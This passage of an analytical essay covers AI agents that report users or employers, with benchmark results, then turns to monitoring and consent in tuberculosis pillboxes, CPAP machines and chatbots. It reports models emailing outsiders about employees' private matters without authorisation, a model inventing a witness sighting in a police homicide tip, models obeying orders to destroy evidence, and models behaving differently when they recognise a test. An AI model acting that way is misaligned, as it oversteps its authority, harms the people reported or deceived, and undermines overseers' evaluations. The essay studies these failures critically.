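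DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.4 mini reported nothing. (OpenAI's content moderation blocked 35 of the scenarios for the two GPT models.) The four models didn't report the job hunters, but they didn't alert anyone to the battery fires either. Their lack of false alarms therefore doesn't show that they can tell when a report is warranted.

The other six models did report, and three of them behaved very differently from one another. The table gives the share of runs in which models sent each kind of email.

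| Issue and email | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM 5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public danger, to a government body | 69% | 20% | 2% |
| Public danger, to the media | 93% | 3% | 0% |
| Internal matter, to anyone | 100% | 64% | 10% |
| Employee's personal matter, to someone inside | 36% | 19% | 7% |
| Employee's personal matter, to a government body | 61% | 1% | 2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was only about 1.1 times as likely to tell the government about a danger to the public as about an employee's private affairs. The software in the base-rate example, by comparison, was 90 times as likely to flag someone at risk as someone who was safe. A government body that received an email from Gemini would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the matter was serious. GLM 5.1 did much better, with a ratio of more than 20, though it still told someone inside the organisation about an employee's private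 affairs in nearly a fifth of runs.

In the corporate scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed someone outside the company in 61% of runs about an employee's loyalty, which includes job hunting, and in 80% of runs about ideology, which includes politics. Some of these emails complained about the employer. In 36% of all runs on personal matters, the model told a government body that the organisation was monitoring its staff. Reporting the monitoring is more defensible than reporting the employee, but the model often reported the employee as well, and even a complaint about monitoring could reveal what the employee had been doing.

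Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to distinguishing serious corporate dangers from personal matters. In the corporate scenarios on patient, product, worker and environmental safety, it emailed someone inside the company in 33% to 56% of runs, depending on the type of danger. It hardly ever reported personal matters. So some models can make this distinction to a useful degree, though even Claude Opus 4.6 often did not report serious dangers.

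Jeong and colleagues' abstract makes the problem sound smaller than their results section does. The abstract gives Gemini 3.1 Pro as an example of models that report users in "at least 3–30% of cases", while the results section puts GLM 5.1 above 35% and Gemini 3.1 Pro above 90%. The detailed results support the higher figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed the media in 93% of runs on public dangers and emailed someone in every run on internal matters. Together, these make up 62% of all runs, before counting any on personal matters. The abstract is technically true because it says "at least", but its range describes the models that reported less often. "Report users" is also imprecise, since many of the emails were about an employer or a dangerous product.

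The choice of recipient was also poor. In 71% of its runs on public dangers, Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed an outside address that was not on the contact list. An outside address used in a personal scenario appeared to belong to a state civil rights office. If a model guesses an address wrongly, it could send confidential documents to a stranger.

### The same model on different tests

Two older benchmarks test only serious wrongdoing. WhistleBench, by Agrawal and colleagues, presents five scenarios in different ways, for instance with different moral framing or available tools. It counts unprompted attempts to send information outside the conversation. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) says these attempts include saving incriminating messages somewhere the user hasn't approved.

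The developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, a four-scenario benchmark, after Anthropic disclosed that its Claude 4 models might contact the authorities if told to "take initiative". In a version that encouraged bold action and provided email access, the government was contacted 77.8% of the time, according to a result quoted in *Recreating Theo’s SnitchBench with LLM* (Willison, 2025).

Jeong and colleagues ran four models on both benchmarks and on real emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The table shows how often each model emailed a government body about a public danger or serious wrongdoing.

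| Model | SurveilBench | WhistleBench | SnitchBench | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20% | 83% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 52% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 20% | 89% | 14% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro reported most often on all four datasets, but the other models' results were less consistent than Jeong and colleagues claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contacted the government in 80% of runs on one benchmark and in none on the Enron emails, even though Enron really had committed fraud. GLM 5.1 came second on WhistleBench and last on SnitchBench. Models don't seem to have a fixed reporting rate that a deployer could look up before installing them. The details of one scenario can also change a benchmark's results a lot when it has only four or five.

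A new version of a model may also behave differently. In July 2025, Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* relayed Browne's finding that Grok 4 would always contact the authorities if it suspected wrongdoing. Its successor, Grok 4.3, reported nothing in SurveilBench. The tests were different, so the difference in results may not come from the model, but a deployer who relied on the 2025 result would have been badly wrong about how Grok 4.3 behaved in SurveilBench.

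Recent reports from developers suggest that models still make mistakes in both directions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four failures by leading models acting as agents, including helping with fraud and coaching whistleblowers. According to a summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of responses. Such transfers are reassuringly rare, and most may have nothing to do with reporting a user, but a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 2,000 transfers in a billion responses.

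Another difficulty is that models often recognise tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's safety tests, reports signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

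Models may even behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. An agent that finds a folder of incriminating memos might guess that researchers are testing whether it will speak up, and act accordingly. Hsu and Arnesen did not study reporting, so it is unclear whether SurveilBench overstates what agents would do in a real office.

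### The witness who never existed

Claude Haiku 4.5 had no evidence for the false tip it sent to the Philadelphia police. The benchmarks mostly test whether an agent responds sensibly to evidence, so this is a different kind of failure.

On 18 July 2026, during the automated test in which the model invented tasks for itself on random web pages, it reached a police page with a tip form for an unsolved homicide. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", named the street given on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The page did not describe a suspect, and the model had invented both the sighting and the description.

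Anthropic's instructions barred its Claude model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's acknowledgement that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A person would probably recognize without being told that inventing evidence about a murder is destructive. The model apparently treated the form as just another form to complete, so the submission may have had little to do with wanting to report a crime.

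The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police told Fortune that they didn't know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them in the week it published its report. By then more than eleven weeks had passed, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

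Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of unintended behaviour and describes their real-world impact so far as minimal. The tip's impact was minimal only because a spam filter happened to catch it. A more convincing message could have taken up detectives' time, raised a family's hopes or cast suspicion on someone who lived on that street. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

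Claude Haiku 4.5 is in Anthropic's "small, fast model class" (*System Card*, 2025), and a stronger model might not have made this mistake. But many deployers choose small models because they are cheap, and the recipient of a report can't easily tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic generally prefers to give Claude good judgement rather than strict rules, but its constitution lists cases where rules work better, including when mistakes would do serious harm, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, and when people would have a reason to manipulate it if it had no firm commitment. Reporting misconduct fits all three. A false accusation can get someone fired, and the benchmarks show that models' judgement can be erratic. If people knew that an agent reported misconduct, someone could plant a forged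 memo in a colleague's folder to trigger a report.

The constitution therefore tells Claude to more or less rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to an outside body could be right in principle once other options have run out, but it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, and it notes that society has no established way of dealing with such reports. Claude can raise its concerns, suggest an alternative, ask for permission or refuse to continue. It can also use a reporting channel set up by someone with the authority to do so.

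OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is blunter. In the versions published in late 2025, OpenAI forbids its models from making the enforcement of laws or morality a goal of their own, and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. The rule applies only to the model, so OpenAI's staff can still refer a ChatGPT user to the police. The two positions are consistent because, in a staff referral, a person reads the conversation first and the company can be held responsible for the decision.

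Models do not always follow these rules. Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not live up to the constitution. When Jeong and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, it emailed someone outside the company in 15% to 33% of runs across the four kinds of corporate safety danger. The researchers had told the agents to act on their own values, which may have encouraged the emails, but nobody had authorised them.

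Both documents are weaker on protecting users from deployers. If the employer has authorised the report, a ban on unauthorised reporting doesn't help the employee with the job offer, and only a separate protection for users would. Anthropic provides one by forbidding operators to turn Claude against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and direct them to emergency services when a life is at risk. OpenAI ranks its most basic rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users', so a deployer can restrict the assistant but can't cancel the basic rules.

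Recognising when a deployer has acted improperly is difficult. Claude should have treated the hidden instruction in the Claude Cowork demonstration as a breach of the student's privacy, but the wording about career growth made it look like ordinary office administration. Newer models may be harder to misuse in this way. Jeong and colleagues note that the system card for Claude Fable 5 shows high refusal rates on a mix of tasks that includes surveillance.

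### The cost of forbidding unauthorised reports

If Claude obeyed its constitution perfectly, it would not tell a regulator about the burning batteries, even if the company clearly intended to hide them. People could be hurt because an agent that had read the memo kept quiet. Many people would admire a human employee who leaked the memo, and a general ban prevents AI agents from protecting people in the same way.

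The agent can still do a good deal without telling outsiders, though. It was asked for a summary, so it should put the fires, the legal duty to report them and the approaching deadline at the top, where an honest manager will see them. It can also refuse to write the message that leaves out the word "fire". A ban on reporting would do less harm if models were better at refusing. gentic.news' *McGill Study* (2026) describes a test in which a chief executive who had harmed an employee ordered 16 models to delete evidence. Twelve obeyed at least half the time, and seven obeyed every time. A model that refused would make the cover-up harder without accusing anyone.

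In the remaining cases, the user is the wrongdoer, doesn't need the agent's help and will ignore its objections. Slavkovik and colleagues think machines should be able to report some of these cases if institutions exist to handle the reports. In their proposal, the agent reports through an authorised channel, normally to the organisation's compliance staff first. If the staff fail to act, the report can go to an independent auditor and then a regulator. An urgent case can skip the first step. A report counts as whistleblowing only if the agent had privileged access to the information and the claim is coherent and not contradicted by reliable evidence. The institution then investigates.

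The false murder tip would have failed this test, because the model had no privileged information and the page gave no description for anyone to match. But a model with access to a company's accounts could pass the test with a coherent but invented allegation of fraud, which only an investigation would show to be false.

Slavkovik and colleagues reserve this procedure for wrongdoing by the organisation that makes or deploys the agent. They treat reports about users as exceptions to a duty of confidentiality, partly to avoid what they call "random snitching". They discuss a smart home that calls the police when it detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's bedroom, and a smart speaker that records people planning a terrorist attack. They don't claim to know exactly what a machine should do in either case, but they favour very strong privacy protection at home and want governments to set the rules.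 The distinction makes sense because a company usually has lawyers and other ways to defend itself, while a teenager may not learn of the report until the police arrive.

A model that reports wrongdoing lacks the safeguards of a human whistleblower, who has usually worked for the employer for some time, can answer an investigator's questions and has something to lose by lying. This difference weakens one argument that supporters of letting models report can make, which is that human whistleblowers are also sometimes wrong and nobody concludes that all of them should be silent. A model's mistakes also repeat, because thousands of offices use the same model. If it misreads union activity as misconduct, it may do so in all of them. According to a commentary published by O'Reilly, the victims of such false alarms will be people who think differently or are merely curious.

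For now, a ban on unauthorised reports is the better policy. The benefit of lifting it depends on models recognising the rare serious case, and their record so far is poor. Most of what a good report would achieve is also still possible under a ban, because a deployer can set up a channel through which the agent passes evidence of serious danger to a trained person, who checks it before anyone outside hears about it. An agent that emails a regulator directly skips this check, which in the base-rate example raised the share of alerts that were right from 12% to 71%.

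The channel has to be narrow, however. If the agent can report anything it finds interesting, it will also pass on job offers and political views, which a reviewer who works for the employer may want to read. The channel should therefore accept only evidence of serious danger or crime, and none of the user's other files. Where the employer is the suspected wrongdoer, as with the batteries, the reviewer needs to work for someone else.

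## What being reported on does to trust and candour

An assistant can report only what its user lets it observe. Someone whose pillbox alerts a clinic can open the lid without taking the pills, and someone who knows that a company may call the police can stop confiding in its chatbot. If many users react this way, reporting destroys the information it depends on, and the users lose whatever good the assistant was doing them. But people can also welcome the attention, such as a nurse ringing to ask how they are.

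### Alarms and stigma in South Africa

People with tuberculosis often want to hide the disease from neighbours or even their own families, and a beeping pillbox can reveal it. *The effect of smart pillboxes on TB stigma among adults* (Jennings, Maraba and colleagues, 2025) examined whether these boxes worsen stigma, using a trial at 18 South African clinics. The trial had raised recorded adherence without improving outcomes. Every patient had a pillbox that recorded each opening. At nine clinics, the box also sounded a daily alarm and lit up when a visit was due, and research staff followed its record live and texted, phoned or visited patients who left it shut. At the other nine, the box stayed silent and nobody followed the record live.

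The 2,469 adults answered ten yes-or-no questions when they started treatment. Those who completed treatment or were cured answered them again at six and 18 months. The table gives the six-month answers.

| Since falling ill, the patient had | Silent box (983 people) | Alarm and live monitoring (907 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Suffered social exclusion | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Faced gossip, insults or loss of respect | 3.0% | 4.9% |
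| Had worse treatment from health staff than other patients | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Felt unclean or dirty | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Told someone outside the household | 56% | 64% |

Jennings and colleagues found no evidence that the alarmed box increased stigma, but with 18 clinics and few reports of stigma, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. For gossip and insults, the confidence interval runs from about a third fewer cases with the alarmed box to eight times as many.

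The biggest difference in the table is in feeling unclean, which 45 people reported in the monitored group and 11 in the other. Jennings and colleagues had too few cases to test this difference. All 45 came from three clinics, and the feeling was already slightly more common in the monitored group at the start (3.0% against 1.8%). The gap was also nearly as wide at 18 months, about a year after treatment ended. A difference between clinics, perhaps in how staff asked the question, could explain the gap equally as well as the alarms could.

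Both groups had a pillbox, so the trial can't show whether owning one is stigmatising in itself. It also didn't follow up patients who abandoned treatment, so it would have missed anyone who gave up because the neighbours had heard the alarm. Answers to the question about telling other people are hard to interpret, because a patient who told a friend may have done so gladly or may have had to explain the noise.

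### The nurse's call and the clinic's van

Interviews from the ASCENT trials suggest that many patients took monitoring as a sign that someone cared. In Gonçalves Tasca, Mganga and colleagues (2024), *Factors related to the utilization of digital adherence technologies in tuberculosis care*, a Tanzanian man who texted a code after each dose said he felt "together with the nurse". An Ethiopian patient in Shewamene, Belachew and colleagues (2024), *Facilitators and barriers to uptake of digital adherence technologies*, said of a nurse, "she calls me because she cares". Some of this goodwill probably came from being spared daily trips to the clinic, which several Ethiopian patients said would have made them lose work or stop treatment.

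False alarms strain this trust. Ethiopian patients who received texts about doses they had already taken worried that staff would think they were neglecting their treatment, and some went to the clinic before their appointments to explain.

Tadesse, Mganga and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility and acceptability of the smart pillbox and medication label*, surveyed 379 people using an ASCENT device in four countries. About a fifth worried that it might reveal their tuberculosis, and a similar share felt uncomfortable using it in front of others. In the Ethiopian interviews, mainly staff raised the fear of exposure. Patients said it didn't trouble them, and one said people usually mistook the pillbox for a lunch box. Staff may have exaggerated the problem, or patients may have played it down to an interviewer they met at their clinic.

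Home visits were a more obvious threat to privacy than the devices. In *Acceptability of Digital Adherence Technologies to support people with drug-susceptible TB* (Dube, Mboniswa and colleagues, 2025), a 26-year-old woman said that when the clinic's van stops at a gate, the neighbours conclude that the person who lives there hasn't been taking her medicine. The visit reveals both the illness and the missed doses. Dube and colleagues suggest that staff use unmarked vehicles, don't wear uniforms, and ask patients how they would like to be contacted. None of the Ethiopian patients had received a home visit, which may be one reason they were so relaxed.

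Some South African patients gave false addresses or made themselves hard to follow up in other ways. A nurse described a patient who opened her pillbox whenever it rang, so her record looked perfect, but her family said she never took the tablets. Other patients carried their tablets in a pocket and left the pillbox at home, which made them look less adherent than they were.

But most gaps in the record had more ordinary causes. In Tadesse and colleagues' survey, 22% of pillbox users had at some point taken their medicine without the box, and 41% of label users had taken it without texting the code. Of the 45 pillbox users, 31 said they hadn't had the box with them, and only one said they hadn't wanted anyone to see it. Tadesse and colleagues suspect stigma partly explains why people left the box behind. Among label users, the most common reason was forgetting to text.

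Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who had accepted a device. Tadesse and colleagues surveyed only current users, and the Tanzanian researchers didn't interview anyone who had stopped. Dube and colleagues interviewed three people who had opted out. One had returned the box because its alarm kept the wrong time, and another admitted that she took her tablets less punctually without it. Neither complained about surveillance, but staff believed that fear of stigma had led other people to refuse to join the trial. Many eligible patients in the ASCENT trials never started using a device, and we can learn very little about why from three interviews.

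### Carers under observation

An assistant in someone's home also observes people it isn't there to help. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (Green, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 24 professional care workers about an imaginary system of cameras and sensors in older people's homes. Several workers wanted the cameras as protection. They described clients who were racist or violent, and families who didn't believe their reports of it.

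The same workers feared that families or agencies would misread the footage. One said that relatives already texted her complaints about how she handled their mother. The workers redesigned the system to include off switches, a sign to show when the family was watching, and a button for logging their work so that the video wouldn't be the only evidence. One wanted "placebo" cameras, visible but switched off, so that the client would behave without anyone recording the carer.

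Some of what the workers wanted to keep private mattered to the client, such as a carer falling asleep or leaving the house at night. One participant suggested that the system remind a neglectful carer first and alert the family only afterwards, much as EthEl does with patients.

Family carers face a related problem when the assistant asks about their own wellbeing. In *CAREMIRROR*, Shi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed 14 carers of relatives with dementia a prototype with mood check-ins, a chatbot and a page for clinicians. Participants generally liked the idea that a clinician might notice they were struggling and follow up. But one said that if the chatbot automatically reported to the doctor, "I might be less willing to have an honest conversation with it."

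The same person had heard of AI note-takers that misunderstood a consultation and left a wrong diagnosis in a patient's records, and feared a summary of these chats could do the same. Shi and colleagues recommend letting carers check and correct a summary before it goes to a clinician. The carer who worried about honesty also wanted the system to ask permission before sharing anything. That worry is one person's prediction about a prototype, but if the reaction is common, automatic reporting would give doctors a falsely cheerful picture of the carers who most need help.

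### A doctor's promise

At least one experiment has measured how a doctor's promise of confidentiality affects what patients are willing to disclose. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 pupils at three Californian high schools to hear a recorded appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. The pupils then filled in an anonymous questionnaire.

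Either promise made pupils more willing to talk about sex, drugs and mental health. About 46% of those who heard one would disclose such things, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The share who would see the doctor again depended on which promise they heard:

| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Would return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Confidential, with exceptions | 62% |
| Completely confidential | 72% |

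Admitting to exceptions therefore put off about one in seven of the pupils who would otherwise have come back to the doctor. The honest, limited promise did better than silence, but that nine-point difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08 on a standard test).

A chatbot company may not gain in the same way by explaining when it reports people. A teenager may expect a doctor to talk to their parents, in which case even a limited promise of confidentiality is good news. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of 1,295 high school students, a quarter said they would forgo care in some situations if their parents might find out. Many chatbot users may assume that nobody else is reading, and for them the same explanation would be bad news.

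Ford's pupils were also reacting to a recording. None of them had to tell the doctor anything or decide whether to book another appointment.

### What people tell chatbots

Chatbot users have good reason to assume that nobody else is reading, because companies rarely tell them otherwise while they are typing. Christakis found in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) that every major provider reserves the right to have people read conversations, but only Google's Gemini warns users of this in the interface. Users' present openness is therefore poor evidence that they accept human review.

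Much of the appeal of chatbots is also that people can use them without involving anyone else. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had turned to conversational AI in a mental health crisis. A third said they had feared that the people they might have turned to would judge them, and 26% hadn't wanted to burden anyone. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care, and their most common reason for using AI was that they didn't want to be a burden.

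Varadarajan and colleagues also found that the more serious people's problems were, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. This is a problem for any reporting policy, because the people it is meant to protect seem to like it least. But they may dislike the policy without becoming less open because of it.

Other studies of attitudes found broadly similar results, with some oddities. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 people whether they would join hypothetical studies that involved talking to a chatbot. People were less willing when more people could see the data or the researchers would keep it for longer, but more willing when the conversations would be used to train AI models, which also carries a risk of leaks. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing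 on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), people talked to a chatbot that treated them either as a stranger or as someone it remembered. Those in the stranger group often said they had opened up because it wouldn't keep or share their data. Unlike the first study, this one involved real conversations, but participants may have been wrong about why they were candid.

Studies of what people type or post have more mixed results. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic, and oversharing was common. The transcripts contained fewer personal details when people could revise them afterwards with help from an AI tool. Some people evidently say more in the moment than they would want on record. In a study described in Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI*, some social media users posted less often and expressed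 less emotion once they knew researchers were monitoring them.

On the other hand, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) covers a study in which people told a chatbot more when they believed it was a person. So believing that a human is listening doesn't necessarily make people say less. But a sympathetic stranger is very different from a reviewer who can call the police, and nobody in these studies was warned that someone might report them.

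### How much silence would be too much

Reporting can still be worthwhile if it makes some people go quiet. Suppose that each person at serious risk gets a benefit C from confiding in a chatbot, for instance because it points them to a crisis line. A report brings a further benefit R, and the system correctly reports a share s of those who confide. If a share d of them would stop confiding once they knew about the reports, reporting helps this group overall as long as

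(1 − d)(C + sR) > C

which means that d must be less than sR / (C + sR). In the earlier base-rate example, s is 0.81 (1,215 of 1,500 people). The rest depends on how much a report helps:

| Value of a report compared with confiding alone | Reporting helps unless this share stop confiding |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 62% |
| Half as much | 29% |
| A tenth as much | 7% |

If chatbot users reacted about as strongly as Ford's pupils did to the exceptions, d would be roughly 14%. Reporting would then be worth it in the first two rows but not the third. The usefulness of the help that follows a report therefore matters as much as the number of people whom reporting deters.

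The formula treats everyone at risk as alike, which probably makes reporting look better than it is. If the people in most danger are the first to stop confiding, as Varadarajan and colleagues' survey might suggest, the losses will be worse than d implies. The formula also ignores the far larger number of users who aren't at risk but might stop discussing a divorce or a drinking problem. On the other hand, C could be negative for some users, as Sophie Rottenberg's mother believed it was for her daughter, and a policy that drove such users back to their friends would do them good.

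### What a decisive study would compare

A company could measure d by randomly assigning consenting adults to different rules before they start chatting. Five groups would separate the main possibilities:

| What users learn at the start | Why include the group |
|---|---|
| Only the usual small print | It measures candour as it is now |
| Nobody at the company will read the chat | It measures candour under a firm promise of privacy |
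| Staff may read worrying chats but will tell nobody | It isolates the effect of a human reader |
| Staff may also alert someone the user has chosen | It adds a recipient the user trusts |
| Staff may also call the police | It adds a recipient the user didn't choose |

Each notice would have to be true, so the company would have to handle the groups' conversations differently. That raises an ethical problem in the second group, where no person could step in. The chatbot should at least offer crisis lines to everyone.

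The main outcome should be what people write about their own lives over several weeks. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) compared what students disclosed with and without a privacy notice. The students learned only afterwards that the study was about privacy, which is a useful precaution. But the sensitive information was built into the tasks, and people may guard their own secrets more carefully.

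Researchers would also need a separate measure of how participants were feeling, because a group that writes less about suicide may be healthier or more guarded. If participants put their names on a questionnaire, the researchers may have to act on the answers, which gives participants the same reason to hold back as they have with the chatbot. An anonymous questionnaire like Ford's would avoid this, but researchers could then compare only whole groups.

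The analysis should count everyone assigned to a group, including those who read the notice and left. We know too little about such people from pillbox research. The researchers should ask them whom they told instead, if anyone, since telling a sister is much better than telling nobody. Detecting a difference as large as the one Ford found in willingness to disclose would take roughly 700 people per group. A study of suicidal thoughts among ordinary users would need far more, because so few of them mention such thoughts in any given week. It would therefore make sense to recruit people who have had them recently.

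## When money or a job depends on being monitored

People who dislike a chatbot's reporting policy can close their accounts. Refusing is harder when a report determines who pays for a medical device, what car insurance costs or whether someone keeps their job. Users have often signed an agreement to be monitored in advance, but that does little to justify the monitoring if they couldn't realistically have refused.

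"Coercion" (1969), an essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, separates offers from threats by comparing a proposal with what would normally have happened. If an insurer normally charges $800 a year, taking $100 off for drivers who share their data is an offer, and adding $100 for drivers who refuse is a threat. But the insurer can turn the threat into an offer by first raising everyone's price to $900 and then taking $100 off for drivers who share. Drivers then pay exactly what they would have paid under the threat, so a form that offers a "discount" may still be charging them extra for refusing.

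Consent can be valid even when refusing would be disastrous. Someone who will die without an operation has every reason to agree to it, but nobody thinks the surgeon has coerced them, because the surgeon didn't cause the illness and asks them to accept only what the cure requires. Similarly, a user's consent to being reported on counts for more when the report is part of providing what they want, and for less when a deployer uses something they need to get information for another purpose.

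### Doctors who answer to someone else

Doctors faced this problem long before the designers of monitoring devices did. A company doctor examines workers for an employer, and an insurer's doctor examines applicants for cover or helps decide whether the insurer will pay for treatment. Both have dual loyalty, meaning they owe duties to the person they assess and to the organisation that pays them. In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a doctor working for the asbestos company Johns-Manville, found signs of lung disease on the X-rays of several workers who still felt well, and advised against telling them. The company kept its experienced workers, who lost the chance to avoid further exposure to the dust.

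Medical codes now try to prevent this. The World Medical Association's International Code of Medical Ethics, revised in 2022, requires doctors who report to a third party about a patient's care to say so at the outset, explain the extent of the commitment and get the patient's consent. The American Medical Association's code requires doctors who work for employers or insurers to judge a person's health without regard to what the employer or insurer would prefer, and to tell the person about important findings, even if they see the person only once. The International Commission on Occupational Health's code generally lets a doctor tell an employer whether a worker is fit for the job and what restrictions are needed, but not the diagnosis. If a bus driver with heart failure had been missing tablets, for example, the doctor would tell the employer only that the driver shouldn't drive for six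 weeks.

These codes call for consent but don't rely on it. A doctor who has the patient's signature must still be objective and hold back the diagnosis. An insurer that supplies a pillbox could follow similar rules by having it show the user each finding first and send the insurer only conclusions, not the raw record. But unlike a doctor, who can refuse an improper order and may lose their licence for obeying it, a pillbox does whatever its deployer has set it to do. The duty therefore has to fall on the deployer, which also has a reason to ignore it.

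### Four hours a night

People with obstructive sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep because their airway closes. A continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP) machine holds the airway open by blowing air through a mask. Many people find the mask uncomfortable and take it off during the night.

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, pays to rent the machine for the first three months. To keep the cover, the patient must see their practitioner again between the 31st and 91st day, and the practitioner must record that the symptoms have improved and that the patient is using the machine enough. CGS Medicare, a contractor that handles Medicare claims, defines enough as at least four hours a night on 70% of nights (21 nights) in a 30-day period during those three months.

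A threshold like this can produce odd results. The three patients below are invented:

| Use over 30 nights | Total hours | Nights that count | Meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours on 21 nights, none on the other nine | 84 | 21 | Yes |
| Three hours and 50 minutes every night | 115 | 0 | No |
| Six hours on 20 nights, two hours on the other ten | 140 | 20 | No |

Only the patient who uses the machine least passes. The other two could still pass in another 30-day period within the trial, but the rule gives them no credit for the hours they have already used the machine.

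Some methods of proof are also weaker than others. In an example from CGS Medicare's *Positive Airway Pressure (PAP)* (2013), a page for equipment suppliers, a patient reads the hours off her machine, and the supplier calculates that she averaged five hours a night over 30 days. An average can't show how many nights reached four hours, and the third patient in the table averages 4.7. The same page rejects machines that record only how long the blower was on, which wouldn't show that anyone was wearing the mask.

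Most newer machines make the phone call unnecessary because a built-in modem sends each night's use to the manufacturer's online service, where the supplier and the clinic can see it. In 2018 Marshall Allen reported for ProPublica that Tony Schmidt, a Texan, had discovered his machine was sending data to its maker, the supplier and his health insurer as well as his doctor. Schmidt had not known about this, so he had no chance to refuse. A patient who does know still has little choice, because the insurer may stop paying without proof of use.

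If a patient doesn't meet the requirements, Noridian tells clinicians in its *Clinician Checklist for Positive Airway Pressure Devices* (2025) that they must reassess the patient to find out why the treatment failed and order a repeat sleep study in a facility. Someone who struggled to sleep in a mask at home must therefore spend a night connected to sensors in a laboratory to get a second chance. A patient who can't face that may have to return the machine or pay for it.

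These people might have done well with more time. RT Magazine reports research from the American Thoracic Society's 2026 conference which found that many patients who struggle at first go on to use the machine successfully for years. Patients who used it for at least two hours a night also had fewer symptoms, even when they missed the four-hour mark. People who felt no benefit may have stopped using it altogether, which would make two hours look more effective than it is. Even so, the treatment doesn't seem to stop working below four hours.

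By the test suggested earlier, patients' consent to this monitoring counts for something. Medicare is paying for a treatment that works only if the patient uses it, so proof of use is clearly connected to the treatment. But Medicare needs to know only whether the patient met the usage requirement in one 30-day period. It doesn't need a record of every bedtime, and the modem stays on after the trial. A patient who agrees to prove that they met the requirement hasn't agreed to share everything else the machine can send.

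An insurer could apply the same rule to the 74-year-old's diuretic, paying for the drug only if they opened the pillbox on at least 21 days out of 30. They could then skip a tablet before a bus journey nine times without losing coverage. The tenth time, they would probably open the lid and leave the tablet inside.

### What the payer can say for itself

Insurers have a good argument for asking for some proof that patients use their equipment. Other people's premiums or taxes pay for it, and an unused machine helps nobody. If insurers never check, suppliers can keep billing for equipment that patients have abandoned. The evidence that monitoring improves health is weak, but this argument doesn't depend on it, because it concerns whether a treatment is worth paying for.

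CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, estimates in *Continuous Positive Airway Pressure Devices & Accessories* that 12.5% of payments for CPAP in the 2024 reporting period, or $146.1 million, were improper. Insufficient documentation accounted for 71.2% of that total, or about $104 million, while treatment that wasn't medically necessary accounted for only 9%, or about $13 million. In the agency's example, the supplier delivered the machine but sent records that lacked the sleep test results. An improper payment may therefore have gone to someone who needed the machine and used it every night. However, the threshold may be one reason the figure for unnecessary treatment is low, so these numbers don't show that the checks are pointless.

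Car insurers have a stronger argument, because tracking can replace cruder ways of setting prices. A careful 20-year-old pays a lot for insurance because other 20-year-olds crash, and sharing driving data lets that person show they are careful. The data can also expose a faked accident. If tracking makes people drive more carefully, it also protects pedestrians and other drivers, which a record of diuretics does not do.

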